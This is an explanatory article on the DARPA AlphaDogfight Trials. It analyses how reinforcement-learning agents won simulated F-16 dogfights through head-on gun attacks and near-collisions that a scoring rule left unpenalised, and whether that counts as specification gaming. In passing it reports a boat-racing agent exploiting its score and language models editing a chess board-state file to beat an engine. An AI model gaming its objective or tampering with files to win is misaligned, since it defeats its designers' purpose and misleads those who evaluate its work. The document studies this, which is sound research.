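# Head-on gun attacks by AlphaDogfight agents and the gap between specified and intended behaviour

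## The trials, the head-on attacks and the rules human pilots train under

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest in which computer programs flew simulated F-16 fighter jets against one another, one on one and with guns only. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the contest from September 2019 to August 2020. A program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, came first, and on the last day it also beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It won largely by flying straight at its opponents and shooting, which the contest allowed but the US Air Force forbids its pilots to do in practice fights.

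The trials therefore bear on what happens when people train a program towards a score that leaves out a requirement everyone in the trade takes for granted. It is debatable whether the ban on head-on shooting was such a requirement or only a safety rule for practice, with no place in a real fight.

### Eight teams and one simulator

Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed the contest, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that its goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". That meant showing that a program could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns and positions that human pilots learn for close combat, and use them in a simulated fight. The trials led up to a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aims to have software handle the dogfighting while the pilot manages the wider battle.

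Eight teams took part, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, and had less than a year to prepare. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator on an open-source model of F-16 flight, wrote practice opponents and hosted the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives APL's own account. The preliminary rounds were in November 2019 and January 2020. Because of the pandemic, the finals moved from Nevada to a live internet broadcast on 18–20 August 2020. The teams fought APL's programs on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the best four competed in a knockout, and the winner then faced the human pilot.

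A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. When the two start out facing, they fly toward each other and pass, which pilots call the merge. In the textbook version, the real fight begins there, with each aircraft turning hard to get behind the other. A fighter's gun points forward, so only the one behind can shoot. Pilots call the best position the control zone, where no manoeuvre by the opponent will shake the pursuer off. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Lockheed Martin's entry, describes the zone as a rough cone stretching back from the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000.

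In a head-on gun attack, the attacker shoots at an opponent who is flying towards it, typically before the merge, without first trying to get behind the opponent. This exposes the attacker to the opponent's gun too.

The simulation represented each aircraft's gun as a narrow cone in front of the nose, called the weapons engagement zone, instead of simulating bullets. The cone covered ranges of 500 to 3,000 feet and angles of at most one degree to either side of straight ahead. An opponent inside it lost health more quickly the closer it was. An aircraft lost the fight when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, a minimum altitude that pilots call the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

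Each team entered an agent, the program that flies the aircraft. Some teams wrote their agent's rules by hand, but Heron and Lockheed Martin both used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The simulator gives the agent the state of the fight (positions, speeds, angles), the agent moves the stick, rudder and throttle, and the agent then receives a number called the reward. Over many fights, training adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The developers choose the reward and the practice opponents but do not script the manoeuvres. Reinforcement learning works well for dogfights partly because, as DeMay and colleagues point out, the simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could practise in an enormous number of fights.

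Heron's agent, Falco, trained for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other agents. Those figures come from Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the finals that draws on Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer. Bell said that Heron's agents were still not very good at flying a week before the first trial, and that in the earlier trials they hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations.

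### Straight at the opponent

The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), published the day after the finals, gives the fullest description of what Falco did. At the start of each fight, the agent immediately turned towards its enemy and flew directly at it while firing, then veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. With this tactic, it had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs.

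These exchanges were very short. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, reports speeds above 500 miles per hour. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at that speed close by nearly 1,500 feet every second. Each would cross the whole depth of the other's engagement zone in about 1.7 seconds, and the last 100 feet would take less than a tenth of a second. (Fighters in a hard turn are often slower than this, so the figures are only a guide.)

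In a head-on duel, both sides can do damage at once, and the side that holds its aim better wins. Bell told Aviation Week that Heron's agent, Falco, beat Lockheed Martin's so often because, when both had their noses on the target, the Lockheed agent's aim would slip out of the cone for a fraction of a second while Falco kept scoring. Bell attributed Falco's steadiness to a control method that favoured smooth flying. Falco issued about 10 commands a second, while many competitors seemed to issue 50.

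Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues call "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks" the key to Heron's success. Each match had 20 rounds, all started from neutral positions, so every round of the final ended in a kill. In the other semi-final, which Lockheed Martin won 13–2 against PhysicsAI, five rounds ended without one.

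Lockheed's agent lost the final to Heron's 16–4, but the rounds were closer than that score suggests. Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed agent, write that it usually failed to survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, but that Heron's typically finished the round with only a little health left. The Lockheed agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, where each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. When it survived the first exchange, it generally gained the better position and kept it. By the ordinary standards of dogfighting it may well have been the better manoeuvrer, but most rounds ended before that could affect the result.

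The agent then faced a human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes Banger as an Air National Guard pilot from Washington, D.C., who had flown the F-16 for over 2,000 hours and had recently graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's school for expert instructors. Banger flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, and felt none of the physical strain of hard turns. The agent received exact data on both aircraft at every instant, which no real sensor provides.

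Falco won all five fights, and Banger never scored a hit. Pressman quotes Banger as saying between rounds, "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working." Dodging the head-on attack did not help much, because the agent could turn in behind the dodging aircraft more easily than a human pilot could.

Accounts differ on whether Banger improved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot survived longer in each successive round. In APL's account, DeMay and colleagues say that Banger got past the early merges only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight to prolong it. Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* likewise describes four quick defeats and a different fifth. APL ran the match, so its account is safer, both on this point and on the score. A figure of 15–0 also circulates, but APL reports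 a set of five engagements, and DARPA likewise gives the result as 5–0.

Like Heron's agent, Lockheed Martin's fired head-on and beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0 in a best-of-five match. Pope and colleagues describe it as taking aggressive shots "from head on and the side" and punishing the pilot's positional mistakes. That report comes from the agent's makers, although Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, is one of the co-authors. Two companies, training separately, therefore produced agents that would fire head-on, though the agents differed in how long they pressed the attack. This makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to a quirk of Heron's training, and suggests a shared cause, such as the simulator or the scoring rule.

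### What pilots may not do in practice

The U.S. Air Force sets the limits on human pilots in *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), an instruction known as AFI 11-214. The edition in force at the finals is dated 8 July 2020, about six weeks before they took place. Two of its rules for air-to-air training are relevant here.

One requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart during practice fights, or 1,000 feet for student pilots, among others. The other requires attackers to cease "any gun attack exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet slant range". Slant range is the straight-line distance between the two aircraft. Aspect is the attacker's position as an angle measured from the target's tail, so an attacker directly behind is at 0 degrees and one directly in front is at 180. An aspect over 135 degrees puts the attacker within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The simulated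 gun reached only 3,000 feet, so a human pilot would have had to call off every head-on shot in the trials during training.

The instruction allows pilots to meet head-on but forbids them to shoot on the way in or pass too close. Each keeps to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the one whose aircraft has its nose higher tries to pass above the other. Press accounts are slightly imprecise about this. The Center for Public Integrity, for example, says that pilots may not directly face off.

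Falco's tactic broke both rules, and breaking the first tends to lead to breaking the second. An agent that keeps aiming until it reaches the inner edge of the engagement zone is 500 feet from its opponent, the closest the separation rule allows. At the closing speed worked out above, it then has about a third of a second before impact.

The most obvious reason for the rules is the risk of collision. The instruction requires aircrew to assume that their opponents do not see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably, and two pilots lining up head-on shots at each other have a strong incentive to hold course until it is too late to turn away. The Center for Public Integrity adds that in combat, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range risks flying into the wreckage and sucking metal into the engine.

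The two reasons apply in different situations. Practice fights produce no wreckage, because the instruction requires pilots who simulate gunfire to fly with the gun unloaded or made safe. Debris is a hazard only when the shooting is real, and as Aviation Week and Sandboxx News correctly note, the training limits would not apply in an actual dogfight. A pilot there would be free to take the head-on shot, but would still have to fly through the target's debris.

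These rules did not bind the agents. AFI 11-214 is written for aircrew and the people who direct them, and the simulator did not enforce it. Aviation Week reports that the simulations left out the protective "bubble" that training standards put around each aircraft. It quotes Javorsek as saying that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and gun angle. Banger, the human pilot, also flew without the rules and at times took advantage of their absence.

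Habit may still have put the human pilot at a disadvantage. Banger argued that training under the rules makes a pilot uneasy about steering towards a possible collision or taking a high-aspect shot, and that the agent would exploit this. This explanation is plausible but probably partial. Lockheed Martin's agent had never flown under an Air Force instruction, yet it lost to Falco in much the same way, nose to nose in the first exchange. Falco's aim would have been a problem for Banger even without those habits.

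*Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), the U.S. Air Force manual that replaced the instruction two years after the trials, keeps both the 500-foot separation and the 135-degree limit.

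## How the scoring and the training rewards led to head-on attacks

Under the contest's scoring rule, a shot from in front did as much damage as a shot from behind. Only distance and aim mattered. Lockheed Martin's team published the formula in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the first of its two papers on the contest. An opponent inside the weapons engagement zone, at a distance of r feet, loses health at this rate per second:

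(3000 − r) / 2500

The rate is zero at 3,000 feet and rises steadily to 1 at 500 feet. Each aircraft starts with a health of 1, so one second of perfect aim at 500 feet would destroy it. The rate is zero everywhere outside the zone, including at any distance under 500 feet.

Under this formula, an attacker that holds its aim from 1,500 feet behind an opponent still needs only 1.7 seconds for the kill and takes no fire in return. Against a good opponent, however, the attacker may need minutes to reach that position, or may never reach it. From a neutral start, a head-on shot becomes available as soon as the two aircraft turn towards each other.

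The simulator also came with a built-in reward, which favoured quick kills. It was the average damage to the opponent over the full 300 seconds of a fight, or zero if the agent itself died. Assuming that damage stays at 1 after a kill, a kill ten seconds into the fight earns about 0.97, and one at the halfway point about 0.5. Damage to the agent did not reduce its reward unless it died, so a winner with 1% of its health left earned as much as an undamaged one. Teams could use their own training rewards instead, as Lockheed Martin did. But the knockout results were also decided only by the number of kills, so a narrow win counted as much as a clean one.

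A scoring rule can take the direction of an attack into account. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an agent a larger reward for a kill the more the attack comes from behind, and a small penalty for every shot. Under a rule like that, the AlphaDogfight agents could still have attacked head-on, but they would have received a smaller reward for it.

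### One head-on pass

If two F-16s fly straight at each other at 450 knots each and both hold perfect aim, they close at 900 knots, or about 1,519 feet per second, and cross the 2,500-foot depth of the zone in about 1.65 seconds. The damage rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 per second as they close, so it averages one half. Each aircraft therefore loses about 82% of its health.

A single head-on pass nearly destroys the opponent. Slower aircraft spend longer in the gun's damage zone, and if both are flying below about 370 knots, a perfect pass kills. Consistent with this, Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that Falco sometimes won in a single pass. However, the simulator's own reward gave nothing to an agent that died along with its opponent, so the tactic is worth using only for the side with the steadier aim.

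Half the damage in a head-on pass is dealt in the last half-second, once the aircraft are within about 1,230 feet of each other. An agent that turns away at 800 feet misses the chance to deal nearly a quarter of the damage. Lockheed Martin's agent tended to turn away at about that distance, while Heron's kept shooting. If both flew at 370 knots with perfect aim and Lockheed Martin's agent turned away at 800 feet, it would be killed and Heron's would be left with 23% of its health. Neither agent aimed perfectly, but this result is close to the narrow wins that Pope and colleagues describe.

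The agent must also aim more precisely as the distance shrinks. One degree to either side is about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet, but less than 9 feet at 500. To collect the full damage, an agent must keep its nose pointed within a few feet of the oncoming aircraft's centre, which puts it close to a collision course.

Nothing in the scoring rule makes the agent turn away at that point. The gun does no damage inside 500 feet, but the agent loses nothing by being there and keeps whatever it has already earned. The separation rule for human pilots forbids them from coming within 500 feet of another aircraft, whereas in the simulator that is only the distance at which the gun stops working.

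### What the simulator left out

Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a near miss or a collision. Their later paper evaluates 13 versions of the Lockheed agent in more than 3,000 fights that ended in a win or a loss, many of them against opponents trained to shoot from any direction. It attributes every win and loss to the gun or the hard deck. Either no two aircraft ever collided or, more likely, the simulator did not check for collisions.

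A destroyed opponent left no debris to fly through. The gun had no scatter, its effect was instantaneous, and the published rules mention no limit on ammunition. The agents also did not have to decide when to fire. According to Aviation Week, this meant Heron did not have to teach its agent when to pull the trigger, for which Bell said training data were very sparse.

The agents had perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. This mattered especially for head-on attacks, which leave little room for error. At 500 feet, a sideways error of ten feet in the opponent's position is enough to miss. Banger's display showed some of the same information, including the distance to the opponent and an icon pointing towards it when it was out of view. But according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, the pilot had to rely on sight, in a low-resolution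 headset.

All of this made a head-on attack less risky or easier than it would be in a real aircraft. Whether the agents learned to make one still depended on how each team trained them.

### Lockheed Martin's rewards

An agent that starts with random control inputs will hardly ever get an opponent into a one-degree cone, so the score alone gives it very little to learn from. Developers often use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". They also say it can keep an agent from finding the best strategy, because the developer has fixed part of the answer in advance. For their own practice opponents, they combined self-play with a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that gradually approached the real fight.

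Lockheed Martin relied heavily on reward shaping. Its agent had three sub-policies, each trained separately and able to fly a whole fight, and a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

The "control zone" sub-policy earned reward for being behind the opponent with its nose on the target, and for closing in during a pursuit. It lost reward when the positions were reversed. Retired fighter pilots helped design these terms, which follow the textbook closely. A later version added a penalty for coming too close, but it applied only to approaches from behind, where the attacker risks overshooting and ending up in front, and not to head-on near misses.

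The other two sub-policies, the "shooters", were not rewarded for being behind the target or penalised for coming too close. They earned reward for gun hits and lost it for taking hits, flying too low and letting the nose drift off the target, whichever way the target was facing. Pope and colleagues wrote that the aggressive shooter was "encouraged to take aggressive shots from the side and head on". Its reward for a hit increased as the range shrank, as in the scoring rule. The conservative shooter earned the same reward for a hit at any range, so it had less incentive to close in. Lockheed Martin's developers were not surprised by head-on shooting because they had trained a sub-policy to do it.

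The shooters' training also favoured immediate shots because it discounted later rewards, as reinforcement learning usually does. Lockheed Martin set the discount at 1% per step, and the shooters took 50 steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 61% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. At the start of a long manoeuvre to get behind the opponent, the reward for the eventual shot would have counted for almost nothing.

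In the team's tests, the agent scored higher once its selector was no longer rewarded for being behind the opponent, but the change in reward may not be the cause. Each version of the full agent fought three fixed opponents, all Lockheed Martin's own, and its score was wins minus losses. The sixth version, whose selector's reward included a term for being behind the opponent, scored 95. The seventh dropped the term and scored 111, but it also had three sub-policies to choose from instead of two. The rise is also smaller than the gap between two variants of the ninth version, listed with five and six days of training, which scored 116 and 134. Lockheed Martin submitted the one that scored 134.

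The tenth version's selector was rewarded only for gun hits and penalised only for taking them, and it reached just 91. The next version restored a reward for keeping the nose on the target, along with a hard-deck penalty, used a different mix of starting positions, and reached 126. Some shaping therefore seems to have helped, but it is unclear from these figures whether rewarding the position behind the opponent did.

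Another choice by Lockheed Martin probably hurt its agent in the final. During training, the team gave each aircraft ten times the normal health, so even the ideal pass at 450 knots would have removed only about 8% of it. Because no single exchange could settle a fight, training fights were longer and more traditional than those in the contest, and a good position after a pass was worth far more. Pope and colleagues suspect this is why their agent broke off early against Heron's. They also gave it no information about the opponent's health and no reward for finishing an opponent off, and they think this led it to give away fights it had nearly won.

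### Heron's training

Brett Darcey, a vice president of Heron, described his company's reward as very simple in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). It depended mainly on the distance to the target and the angle between the agent's nose and the target, with some other terms built on those two. "We never told it to shoot on the merge like that," he said.

A head-on attack earns this kind of reward because flying straight at an oncoming opponent keeps the angle near zero and closes the distance as fast as possible. But a chase from behind can earn it too, so the reward does not explain why Falco came to prefer the head-on shot.

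Darcey attributes the head-on attacks to the league, the pool of agents that Heron trained against one another. As the agents improved at basic fighter manoeuvres, they became so hard to hold in the gun's cone that many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could open with a head-on shot, and look for more such chances if the opponent did not cooperate. These agents won more often, and Heron kept the winners. Darcey presents this as what the team thinks happened, reconstructed after the event. The explanation fits the scoring rule, under which two agents that can both defend their tails have little to try other than a head-on shot.

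If Darcey is right, the scoring rule shaped Falco by affecting both what the agents practised and which of them Heron kept. Tech Monitor quotes Bell as saying that the agents in the league had different reward structures and different neural networks. They all had to win in the same simulator, however.

Several of Heron's rivals built more of the pilots' knowledge into their agents. *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* (Host) reports Darcey's view that Heron won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to choosing tactics, while others used hand-written expertise or a mixture. Aurora Flight Sciences mixed the two. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) describes the objective of Aurora's agent as reducing the enemy's health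 to zero, with no requirement about position. But the agent's training curriculum went from the easiest starts, directly behind the opponent, to the hardest, directly in front of it. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose team came sixth, interviewed fighter pilots, who described getting behind the opponent and staying there as critical to winning (GTRI, 2020).

This advice does not fully explain why the other teams did worse, because Heron also aimed better and Falco could fight in the traditional way when it had to. Darcey told Overt Defense that when Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger declined the head-on merge, Falco was able to get behind them and shoot.

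Heron prioritised precise flying. Darcey said the team wanted its agents to be able to exploit any opportunity before it taught them to recognise one. In early 2020, after progress had stalled, Heron switched from soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Lockheed Martin used, to proximal policy optimisation, and largely restarted training.

Falco's low control rate was part of the same effort. In a live question-and-answer session reported by Aviation Today, Bell explained that with only about ten commands a second, the agent had to ensure its path would keep the opponent in the cone for the next three seconds. In the 450-knot example, the aircraft cross the whole zone in about 16 commands, well within those three seconds. An agent that has lined up properly before entering the zone needs few corrections inside it.

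The four billion dogfights commonly attributed to Falco's training were almost certainly control steps. *AI Versus Ace*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the agent with four billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience. Futurism gives the same numbers but calls them simulations. At those numbers, each dogfight would last a tenth of a second, which is how long Darcey believed a control step was. Four billion steps of that length add up to 12.7 years. They would make about 1.3 million fights if every fight had run for the full 300 seconds, and more if fights were shorter. Darcey's figure for the submitted agent is 31 years, or nearly ten billion steps, so the four billion may cover only part of its training.

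Bell told Sandboxx News that the agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and to limiting its own risk, and that it would take a neutral merge with a 51% chance of a kill. That is the right threshold if one of the two aircraft is sure to be shot down and the agent's own loss counts exactly as much as a kill. If its loss counted three times as much, the agent would need a 75% chance, and if it counted nine times as much, 90%. In the contest, losing a round hurt a team no more than winning one helped it. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

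## Whether the behaviour departed from what the designers intended

The specified behaviour in a contest is whatever earns the score, which in the AlphaDogfight Trials meant shooting down the opponent and surviving. The intended behaviour is what the designers wanted, including requirements they never wrote down. Falco did what the score rewarded. DARPA's and APL's stated aims and their reactions to the result are the evidence for whether it also did what they wanted.

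Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In the best-known example, described in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, an agent played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that an agent chasing points would also race. Instead, it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, knocking them over, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it outscored human players by about 20%. In 2025, Palisade Research found that language models told to beat a strong chess engine sometimes edited the file recording the board position instead.

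A surprising way of winning is gaming only if the designers wanted something more than a win. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, describes a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that stunned its opponent, Lee Sedol, so much that he left the room. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move was a legitimate new tactic because it served the purpose of Go, which is to win within the rules.

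An agent can also benefit from an error in the simulator. In that case the objective may be sound, and the remedy is to fix the simulator. Javorsek, the DARPA manager, raised this possibility straight after the final. Verdict quotes him as saying that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact", and that there had been "some peculiar behaviours". Neither APL nor Heron identifies such an artefact in its account, though the apparent lack of collisions in the simulator comes close to being one.

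Finally, a match can be unfair because one side has better information or equipment. The agent may then be doing what its designers hoped, but its victory is weak evidence that it is more skilled. Critics of the trials often did not distinguish this complaint from the others.

### The argument for a specification failure

The argument is that DARPA wanted flying that pilots would recognise and trust, but the scoring rule left out limits that pilots observe. On this view, Falco won by using that omission, in a way that defeated the contest's purpose.

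There is good evidence of what DARPA intended. DeMay and colleagues write that the trials were meant to explore whether agents "could effectively learn basic fighter maneuvers", and Javorsek described the goal in the same terms. A head-on charge is poor evidence that an agent has learned these maneuvers. Javorsek also said before the last match that, whoever won, the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI" (Aviation Today, 2020).

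But APL also lists three core questions that the trials had to answer. One is whether an algorithm can learn to perform air combat within visual range, which is a broader aim than flying by the textbook. The other two concern attracting unusual companies and testing the contest format. APL answers yes to all three. It judged that most teams' agents could carry out a range of attacking, neutral and defensive manoeuvres by the finals, so the field as a whole had learned textbook flying, even if the champion mostly won without it.

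Javorsek was also satisfied, saying in DARPA's announcement of the result that the trials had accomplished "exactly what we'd set out to do" and telling Aviation Week that success meant convincing even a couple of pilots that the agent looked "intelligent and creative". These remarks deserve less weight than earlier ones because they followed a result that DARPA had every reason to celebrate. Still, a designer who asks for creativity has little reason to object that the agent departed from the manual.

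Pilots may also trust flying they would never do themselves. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the final for DARPA, said that in the fighter world "we trust what works", and Bell of Heron told Sandboxx News much the same. Banger, who had just lost five fights, told Aviation Week that it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny that he trusted the agent's fine control and its ability to get kills. Scharre suggests that militaries will find it easier to trust an agent with an obvious advantage, such as quick reflexes, than one whose reasoning they cannot follow. Falco's head-on attack is an obvious advantage in this sense, because anyone watching could see how it won.

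This is trust in a weapon, but DARPA also wanted a partner for human pilots. Darcey of Heron conceded to Overt Defense that Falco was not ready for that role. Darcey said a human pilot would not fly those head-on passes, so in a two-against-two fight, an agent that expected its wingman to fly them would "have a problem". Sandboxx News also wrote that the agent might be too aggressive to make a reasonable wingman. The claim about DARPA's aims is therefore only partly right. DARPA did not insist on textbook flying, but it wanted agents that pilots could work with, and Falco's training had not prepared it for that.

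### Limits for practice and limits for war

The scoring rule left out the limits on distance and gun angle. Javorsek had flown F-16s and must have known both limits, so the omission was probably not due to ignorance. It may have been a reasonable choice, because the limits protect people during practice and do not describe how to fight well.

Falco's habit of shooting first may have been closer to the demands of war than the long turning fight that pilots expected to see. The best argument for this comes from Commander Colin Price, who led a US Navy F/A-18 squadron, in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. Price writes that the goal at the merge is always to kill the enemy before the enemy can shoot. He says practice fights obscure this because the pilots keep going after they have exchanged shots, to learn from the rest of the fight.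 Crews arrive at the debrief proud of their gun footage, then discover that the other aircraft had hit them much earlier.

Price does not think humans should copy the head-on gun attack. The pilot would have about three seconds to judge range, lead and the plane of the target's motion while also avoiding a collision. Price calls it a low-probability shot even without the ban. The tactic could therefore be good for Falco but bad for a human pilot, so the fact that pilots do not use it does not prove it is unsound.

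Scharre goes further and treats the shot as an inhuman advantage, made possible by precision that people lack. Shots that are banned in training might look unfair in a game, Scharre writes, but "War isn't fair", and armed forces would probably welcome them. (Scharre gives the score against Banger as 15–0. Price's article suggests where that number comes from: it counts 15 valid gun attacks by the agent, and none by Banger, over the five fights.)

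Scharre's argument is convincing for the shot but not for the near-collision that followed it. The practice rules do not apply in wartime, but collisions and debris are still dangerous. A commander might accept those risks for a cheap, uncrewed aircraft. Peter Singer of the think tank New America told the Center for Public Integrity that AI-flown aircraft could serve as sacrificial lambs, absorbing fire meant for human pilots. But DARPA planned to keep a pilot on board, and passing within 100 feet of an enemy is as dangerous for that pilot in war as in practice.

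The designers also kept at least one practice rule, the hard deck. Price explains that Navy pilots usually set it 5,000 feet above the ground, and that anyone who drops below it is out of the fight, which they call a "rocks kill". APL set a lower one in the simulator, at 1,000 feet. It had a practical reason to include the rule, since a simulated aircraft needs some equivalent of the ground. But the rule meant that the contest was not a pure model of war, in which a desperate pilot could use that last thousand feet.

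Falco learned to avoid the hard deck, because breaching it lost the fight. Heron made this a priority for the finals after its early agents had trouble with the deck, and Falco stayed above it even when Banger took the last fight down near it. The lack of a penalty for collisions is therefore a more likely reason that Falco did not avoid them than the one in the Center for Public Integrity's report, which said that the agent "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts". The report added that this showed both why AI might find novel solutions and why people must watch it for unintended consequences, and that warning is fair even though the explanation is slightly inaccurate.

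### How much the win depended on the omission

Geometry suggests that Falco's most frequent attack could not have worked under the 500-foot rule. Suppose again that two F-16s meet head-on at 450 knots each. If one holds its course and the other turns away at 9 g, about the hardest turn the aircraft can make, the turn has to start at roughly 2,850 feet for them to pass 500 feet apart. The gun does damage only within 3,000 feet, so the attacker would remove less than 1% of its opponent's health. If both turned away, in opposite directions, they could wait until about 2,100 feet, and each would lose around a tenth of its health, compared with 82% in a full pass. These figures overstate the damage, because a real aircraft also needs time to roll and build up the turn.

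An agent obeying the separation rule would therefore have had to do most of its damage from other angles. This might have turned Lockheed Martin's 16–4 defeat into a close match or even a win. Lockheed's agent usually had the advantage once it survived the first exchange, and under a 500-foot rule it would nearly always have survived it. But Heron would have trained a different agent under that rule, so nobody can say who would have won.

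The omission probably mattered less against Banger. In the fifth fight Banger got through the early merges, and Falco still won the long turning fight that followed. One fight is weak evidence, but Banger had the advantage of being able to adapt between rounds. *Rise of the Machines?* (Peterson, 2020) reports that the agent also learned Banger's patterns, but Aviation Week's more detailed account says the contest did not allow agents to learn during the events.

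Banger said the agent exploited habits formed under the training rules, but did not conclude that it should have followed those rules. In combat against a single adversary, Banger told Aviation Week, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". Banger was describing an autonomous system fighting one opponent, which avoids the two hardest problems with Falco's tactic, the danger to a pilot on board and the confusion of a wingman.

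Mock put more weight on the agent's aim, calling it a "superhuman aiming ability" in commentary quoted by Peterson. In the same commentary, Mock called the contest "a far cry" from flying an F-16 in real manoeuvres. The two judgements are consistent, since the aim depended on conditions that no real fight offers. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* adds that the contest had no missiles, radar or wingmen, and that neither side had to think about fuel or other threats. Mock warned against treating the result as either definitive or a bad outcome.

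Falco's aim depended more on knowing exactly where the target was than on reacting quickly, and some reports overstated the role of speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the agent could make adjustments on a "nanosecond level", but Falco issued ten commands a second, which is about a hundred million times slower.

John Venable, a former F-16 pilot then at the Heritage Foundation, thought the match was meaningless because the organisers had given the agent information it would not have in a real aircraft. In Business Insider's *Former Navy TOPGUN instructor says the AI that defeated a human pilot*, he said the contest was "gamed to a point where you can't beat it". He was criticising the organisers, though out of context the quote could be mistaken for an accusation of specification gaming.

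Venable (2020), in *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?*, illustrates the advantage of better information with a practice fight from the early 1990s. Venable flew alone against two other F-16s, a fight the single aircraft normally loses. A radio fault forced the other two pilots to coordinate on a frequency that Venable could hear. Knowing what each was about to do, Venable killed both in all five engagements without dying once. Falco had far better information than Venable had in that fight.

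This is a strong objection to treating the 5–0 score as a measure of skill. Darcey largely accepted it, telling Overt Defense that the agent "absolutely" had a great advantage and that the aim had been to show the technology deserved to be taken seriously. But that advantage does not explain why Falco beat the other agents, which had the same information, or show that the scoring rule was wrong. With noisy sensors and the same rule, an agent might still have tried head-on shots but missed more of them.

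### Would the designers have changed the rule?

One way to sort out these complaints is to ask whether the designers would have changed a rule after seeing the behaviour it allowed. OpenAI's researchers would obviously have changed a score that rewarded a boat for circling in a lagoon. For the dogfights, the answer varies from one behaviour to another and is partly a guess, though the designers' remarks and choices give some guidance.

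The designers would almost certainly have kept the rule that an agent wins when its opponent hits the altitude floor. Human pilots score their practice fights that way, and forcing an opponent down until it runs out of room is an accepted way to win. Banger tried it on Falco in the fifth fight. Some of these wins are weak evidence of the winner's skill, because early agents often flew into the floor through their own poor control. But the loser still failed at something the designers wanted it to learn, and agents learned it well under this rule.

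Falco aimed with perfect information, and the designers would have changed that part of the set-up but not the score. APL considered this information unrealistic and had already tried to reduce the gap by designing Banger's display to match it. The advantage made the match against Banger unfair, but it was not specification gaming, because everyone involved knew about it in advance and Falco did nothing to obtain it.

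The evidence favours leaving the rule alone for the head-on shot, at least in a simulated contest. APL credits Heron's forward gun attacks with winning the tournament and does not list them among the unrealistic features. Seven months after the final, Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, still presented Falco's first fight against Banger to a conference as part of the proof that AI outperforms humans in some aspects of air combat. A designer who thought the tactic had spoiled the experiment would be unlikely to choose that fight. The shot looks like a legitimate new tactic, although the simulator made it easier and safer than it would be in a real aircraft.

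The 100-foot pass, by contrast, had no military value, because the gun did nothing inside 500 feet. It was only a by-product of holding aim for as long as possible. It is hard to imagine Javorsek or APL accepting it in an aircraft with a pilot on board, so the argument for a specification failure succeeds here.

Making collisions fatal in the simulator, the obvious fix, might not have made the agents pass much farther apart, even though the built-in reward already gave nothing to an agent that died. With exact knowledge of both aircraft, an agent could learn to miss by just enough, and 100 feet is already a miss. The pilots' 500 feet includes a margin for misjudgement and for an opponent who turns the wrong way, and an agent might not meet either often in training. To get that margin, the designers would have had to add debris and sensor errors to the simulator, or write a minimum distance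 into the rules.

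## Writing the missing safety rules into later agents and real aircraft

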